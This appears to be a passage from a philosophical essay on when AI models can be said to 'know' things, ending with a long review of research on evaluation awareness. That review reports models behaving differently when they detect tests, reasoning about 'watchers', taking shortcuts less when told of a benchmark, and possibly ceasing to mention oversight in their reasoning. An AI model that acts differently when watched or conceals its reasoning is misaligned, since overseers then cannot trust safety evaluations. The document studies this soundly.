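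If he is right, no conversation of an hour or less could prove that something thinks. A user could ask the machine about Koraku-en in a hundred different ways and get a good answer every time. Only someone who looked inside would discover that the answers were unconnected.

The machine would be too large to build. Suppose that a user could reply to each message in 1,000 sensible ways. After 30 replies there would be 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Its size did not matter to Block, because he was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the ability to behave sensibly, and one merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind.

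But size does matter when we want to know how a real chatbot works. The weights of Llama-3-8B take up about 16 gigabytes, which is enough for the text of many thousands of books but far too little for Block's list. So when a model converses sensibly for an hour on subjects its user has chosen, we can be sure it isn't looking up whole conversations.

The system could still be looking up some of its answers. "Where is Koraku-en?" has a one-word answer that takes almost no space to store, so the kind of lookup Block described is quite realistic for a single well-known fact, though absurd for a whole conversation. A stored answer isn't necessarily a failure to know, since many people have simply memorised the capital of Burkina Faso. Block's machine, however, lacks any connection between one answer and another.

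### Whether knowledge requires predictable behaviour

Another argument for withholding the word comes from discourse analysis, which studies what people do with words in conversation. When a girl counts some apples correctly and her teacher says she knows how to count to ten, the teacher implies that the girl can also count pears, will notice if someone skips a number, and will do many other things, too many to list. On this analysis, people who attribute knowledge or belief treat a piece of behaviour as an instance of a much broader disposition. They can justify this by arguing that nothing else could explain the behaviour.

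If the girl miscounts in the afternoon, the teacher can say that she was tired and still maintain that she knows how to count. According to the argument, we cannot excuse machine learning systems this way, because they fail in ways we can neither predict nor explain away. A correct answer therefore never assures us of the wider disposition, and it is meaningless to say that the system knows something. We can say that an alarm clock knows when to ring, but this is trivial, because the clock can do so little that "knows" implies almost nothing about what else it will do.

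This argument dates from 2020, when machine learning mostly served narrow purposes such as classifying images. Researchers had found that they could make a program classify a school bus as an ostrich by changing the photograph in ways no human would notice. Today's chatbots are much steadier and can do far more. A chatbot that says Koraku-en is in Okayama will usually also plan a trip there, correct a user who thinks it is in Kyoto, and do both in Spanish. The teacher's remark about the girl implied that she could do a similar variety of things.

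Chatbots still fail in odd ways, and Broersen suggests that we may be much too quick to attribute knowledge-based agency to them. Cappelen and Dever think such failures tell us little about whether a system has a mind. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who unfairly conclude that humans are mindless because humans cannot remember everything that happened 742 days ago. But the aliens could soon learn what humans tend to forget and allow for it, whereas people are still learning which mistakes to expect from chatbots, and each new model makes different ones.

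The requirement that nothing else could explain the behaviour is too strict even for humans. If a woman runs towards a bus stop, we may say that she knows the bus is about to leave, although she might just be out for a run. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) investigates the hypothesis that people attribute beliefs that explain behaviour well, which a belief can do even when other explanations are possible.

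We can also know that someone has a broad disposition without being able to predict exactly what they will do. A chess champion's opponents cannot foresee her moves, but they can be fairly sure that she will beat a beginner. The same is true of a chatbot that has answered hundreds of varied questions about Japanese gardens. The discourse-analytic argument is therefore a good reason to test a system in many different ways before saying that it knows something. It would be a reason never to say so only if we could not infer from such tests how the system behaves elsewhere.

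### Picking out good informants

Edward Craig's proposal that the concept of knowledge serves to flag reliable informants offers another way to judge how much opacity matters. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), he imagined people who must get some of the information they need about their surroundings from one another. They need informants who are likely to be right about the question at hand, and they must be able to recognise them by some sign that correlates with being right. A guide's badge is such a sign if the city gives badges only to people who have passed an exam.

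Opacity prevents us from seeing how a chatbot reached its answer, which might have helped us judge whether it is a good source. But a good track record can be just as useful. A visitor to Okayama would probably learn nothing from a scan of the guide's brain, but would learn a lot from hearing that 980 of the last 1,000 people she directed had found their way. If a chatbot has a similar record on questions about famous gardens, we can recognise it as a good source on that subject without knowing how it works.

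A record helps only if the next question resembles the earlier ones, and nobody can build a record on questions whose answers can't be checked. Developers also replace the model behind a chatbot while keeping the product's name, so the record may belong to a different model. If a system behaves differently when someone is checking its answers, the record may not show how it behaves the rest of the time. In all these cases, it would help to see how the system reached its answer.

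Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things, from mere sources of information, such as tree rings, from which we can work things out. A chatbot with a perfect record might be only a source. Saying "it knows" would then be a helpful way to recommend it, but could still be false. Conversely, a burglar knows where he hid the jewels even though the police cannot rely on what he says. Craig accepted that the concept of knowledge has come to apply to people who would be no use to an inquirer.

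One could also treat chatbots as informants without claiming that they literally are. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell proposes modelling AI systems as testifiers, drawing on Mary Hesse's account of analogy. Hesse discussed how physicists think of a gas as a collection of tiny billiard balls, which helps them predict its pressure even though molecules are not coloured or shiny. Someone who follows Bell can ask how far to defer to an opaque system, as they would with a human witness, without deciding whether it knows anything.

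### A worked example

How much does it matter if we can test only a model's behaviour? Suppose we are trying to decide between two explanations of why a model answers "Okayama". On the first, it has a robust internal representation of where the garden is, which it uses in many different tasks. On the second, it has only a shallow association between the garden's name and the city's. We begin by thinking that the two explanations are equally likely, and the model then passes these tests:

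| Test | Chance of passing with a robust representation | Chance of passing with a shallow association | Probability of a robust representation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: it gives the right city in many different wordings. | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Implication: it answers questions that depend on the location, such as whether the garden is west of Kyoto. | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Intervention: when researchers alter the state that seems to represent the location, the model's other answers about the garden change to match. | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.98 |

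All the probabilities are invented. We calculate the last column with Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by how much likelier the result is on one explanation than on the other. The odds start at 1 to 1. Passing the paraphrase test is 1.5 times as likely (0.9/0.6) with a robust representation, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the probability becomes 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. The implication test multiplies the odds by 4, giving 6 to 1, and the intervention multiplies them by 7, giving 42 to 1.

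The paraphrase test changes the probability only a little because a model with a shallow association would probably pass it too. Learning by imitation weakens evidence in this way. Failing a test can lower the probability, which would have fallen to 0.27 if the model had passed the paraphrase test but failed the implication test.

We can only multiply like this if the tests are independent given each explanation. For example, if the model has a shallow association, passing one test must not make it more likely to pass the next. This assumption could easily be false, because a travel website might contain both the paraphrases and the implications, and a model that has memorised one has probably memorised the other. If a model with a shallow association has a 0.6 chance of passing the implication test after passing the paraphrase test, instead of 0.2, the probability of a robust representation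 rises only to 0.67 after the second test. It then rises to 0.93 after the third, if that test is independent of the others. If the second test merely repeats the first, passing it leaves the probability at 0.60.

On the original figures, someone who cannot look inside the model can still reach a probability of 0.86 that it has a robust representation. Opacity therefore deprives us of some evidence, but the rest is still useful. Opacity matters more to someone who starts out sceptical. If we had started with a probability of only 0.05, passing the two behavioural tests would raise it to 0.24, and the intervention would then raise it to 0.69.

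Even a probability of 0.98 would not mean that the model almost certainly knows where the garden is, because a model can have a robust representation of something false, or of something true that it acquired by luck. Its success may also have other explanations that we haven't thought of.

### "The model knows it is being tested"

Developers test their models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than it would elsewhere. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness, and often describe it as knowledge, as in the title of a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reports a finding by the company Neo Research that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they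 are in an evaluation.

Whether "This is a test" is true depends on the conversation, unlike "Koraku-en is in Okayama". A model therefore cannot have memorised the answer, and researchers can check whether its answers change with the facts. Because only truths can be known, a model can know that it is being tested only during a test.

Needham and colleagues found that models distinguished tests from other conversations much better than chance, though not as well as people did. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists some of the clues they identified, such as technical terms from evaluations, a tool for submitting answers, and unusually formal language. These are reasonable clues. A job applicant who noticed that a customer complaint was oddly formal and came with an answer sheet might well know it was an exercise.

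#### What models write in their reasoning

Much of the evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes how its model o3 changed during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On tests of whether it would behave as intended, the share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of its abilities, the share stayed at zero.

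OpenAI's researchers nevertheless found it hard to answer the question "does the model think it's in an alignment evaluation?" The model used words such as "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, and began to use others, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whoever or whatever might be checking its work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed its tests to another organisation, Redwood Research. But GPT-5 seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety, so it may not have been mistaken about who was testing it.

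How often a model mentions a test may depend on whether the test matters to what it is doing. In one of OpenAI's experiments, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated. During training, the model began to reason about the evaluation much more often when a high score would prevent its release, but not when a low score would. Since the prompt mentioned the evaluation in both cases, the difference doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated in one case and not the other.

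Researchers also differ on which remarks they count as signs of awareness. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) list comments about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario" as signs. But a novelist trying out a plot might also give a chatbot an artificial scenario, and a chatbot that pointed this out would not be saying that it was being tested.

#### How often models are wrong about it

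Finding out whether a model recognises tests also requires checking how it behaves outside them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November 2026. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of people using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, references to being in a test appeared in its reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

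The models therefore respond to real differences between tests and ordinary use, but they also raise false alarms. Suppose a model says it is being tested in 70% of tests and 10% of real conversations. If tests and real conversations are equally common, about 88% of these statements are true. If only one conversation in a hundred is a test, about 7% are true. So the generality problem arises again, because whether we call the model reliable depends on which mixture of conversations we consider.

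A shop assistant might suspect one customer in ten of being an inspector from head office. If one of them is an inspector and she suspects him only because he is wearing a suit, as she does with the others, she is right but doesn't know that he is an inspector. Similarly, a model that treats anything with a tidy list of instructions as a test wouldn't know that it was being tested, even when it was.

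False alarms may be much rarer in most ordinary use than in Hsu and Arnesen's sample. For its earlier article, OpenAI examined a sample of its staff's conversations with Codex, and reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the studies used different models and criteria, and Hsu and Arnesen chose real cases that resembled a test.

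#### What internal states add

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched the activations of six open models for a signal of whether the model was being evaluated. They built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as a statement that the model was talking to a real user paired with a statement that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the probe to distinguish real users' messages from questions in an honesty test. At the best layer of every model, the probe scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

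The probe might be responding to the style of the questions and not to whether they came from a test. Viliana Devbunova raised this possibility in *Is evaluation awareness just format sensitivity?* (2026), which *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites. A child's homework question can look exactly like one from a mathematics test for language models, and a model that recognised only the format would treat both the same way.

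Heidari and colleagues also had another model judge whether the six models said they were in a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses received the lowest score. The probe's scores hardly predicted which responses would mention a test, and were mostly no better at this than a random direction in the activations. We therefore cannot simply take a model's statements as reports of what the probe detects.

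The researchers also altered the activations of four of the models. When they pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, three of the four models wrote more about being in a test. This shows that the direction can affect what a model writes, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, as with the injected "bread".

Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on such internal signals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the company examined transcripts of automated tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared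 with 36% for Opus 5.5.

This is closer to evidence of belief than a probe's score alone, because it concerns how the model uses the signal. However, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. All the transcripts came from tests, so the 43% doesn't show how often the same internal signals would appear when nobody was testing the model.

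Models may also recognise tests more often than these measurements suggest. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its measurements of this are imperfect. A model might also learn to stop mentioning tests. In one of OpenAI's test scenarios, the share of attempts in which o3 reasoned about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by its release, and OpenAI could not say whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

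#### More careful wording

Most of these findings support something weaker than "the model knows it is being tested":

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning mentions a test. | "The model wrote that this might be a test." |
| It mentions a test much more often in tests than in similar real conversations. | "The model can distinguish these tests from real use better than chance, with this rate of false alarms." |
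| A probe separates test questions from users' messages. | "The model's activations carry information that distinguishes these two sets of text." |
| Changing the activations changes what it writes about tests. | "This internal signal can affect what the model writes about tests." |
| Its choices change when the prompt describes the task as a test. | "The model acts differently when told that it is in a test." |

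The word "knows" comes closest to being justified when the prompt truthfully tells the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the figure for the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had a good reason to believe it was in a test, and its behaviour seems to have depended on that reason. But peralice calls the result very tentative, and the line may have discouraged shortcuts just because it sounded like a warning.

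Even when a model knows it is being tested, that knowledge may not explain its behaviour. The six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls this somewhat surprising, because one would expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. Part of the explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly worked out that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, perhaps because they took the genuine warnings for a trick.
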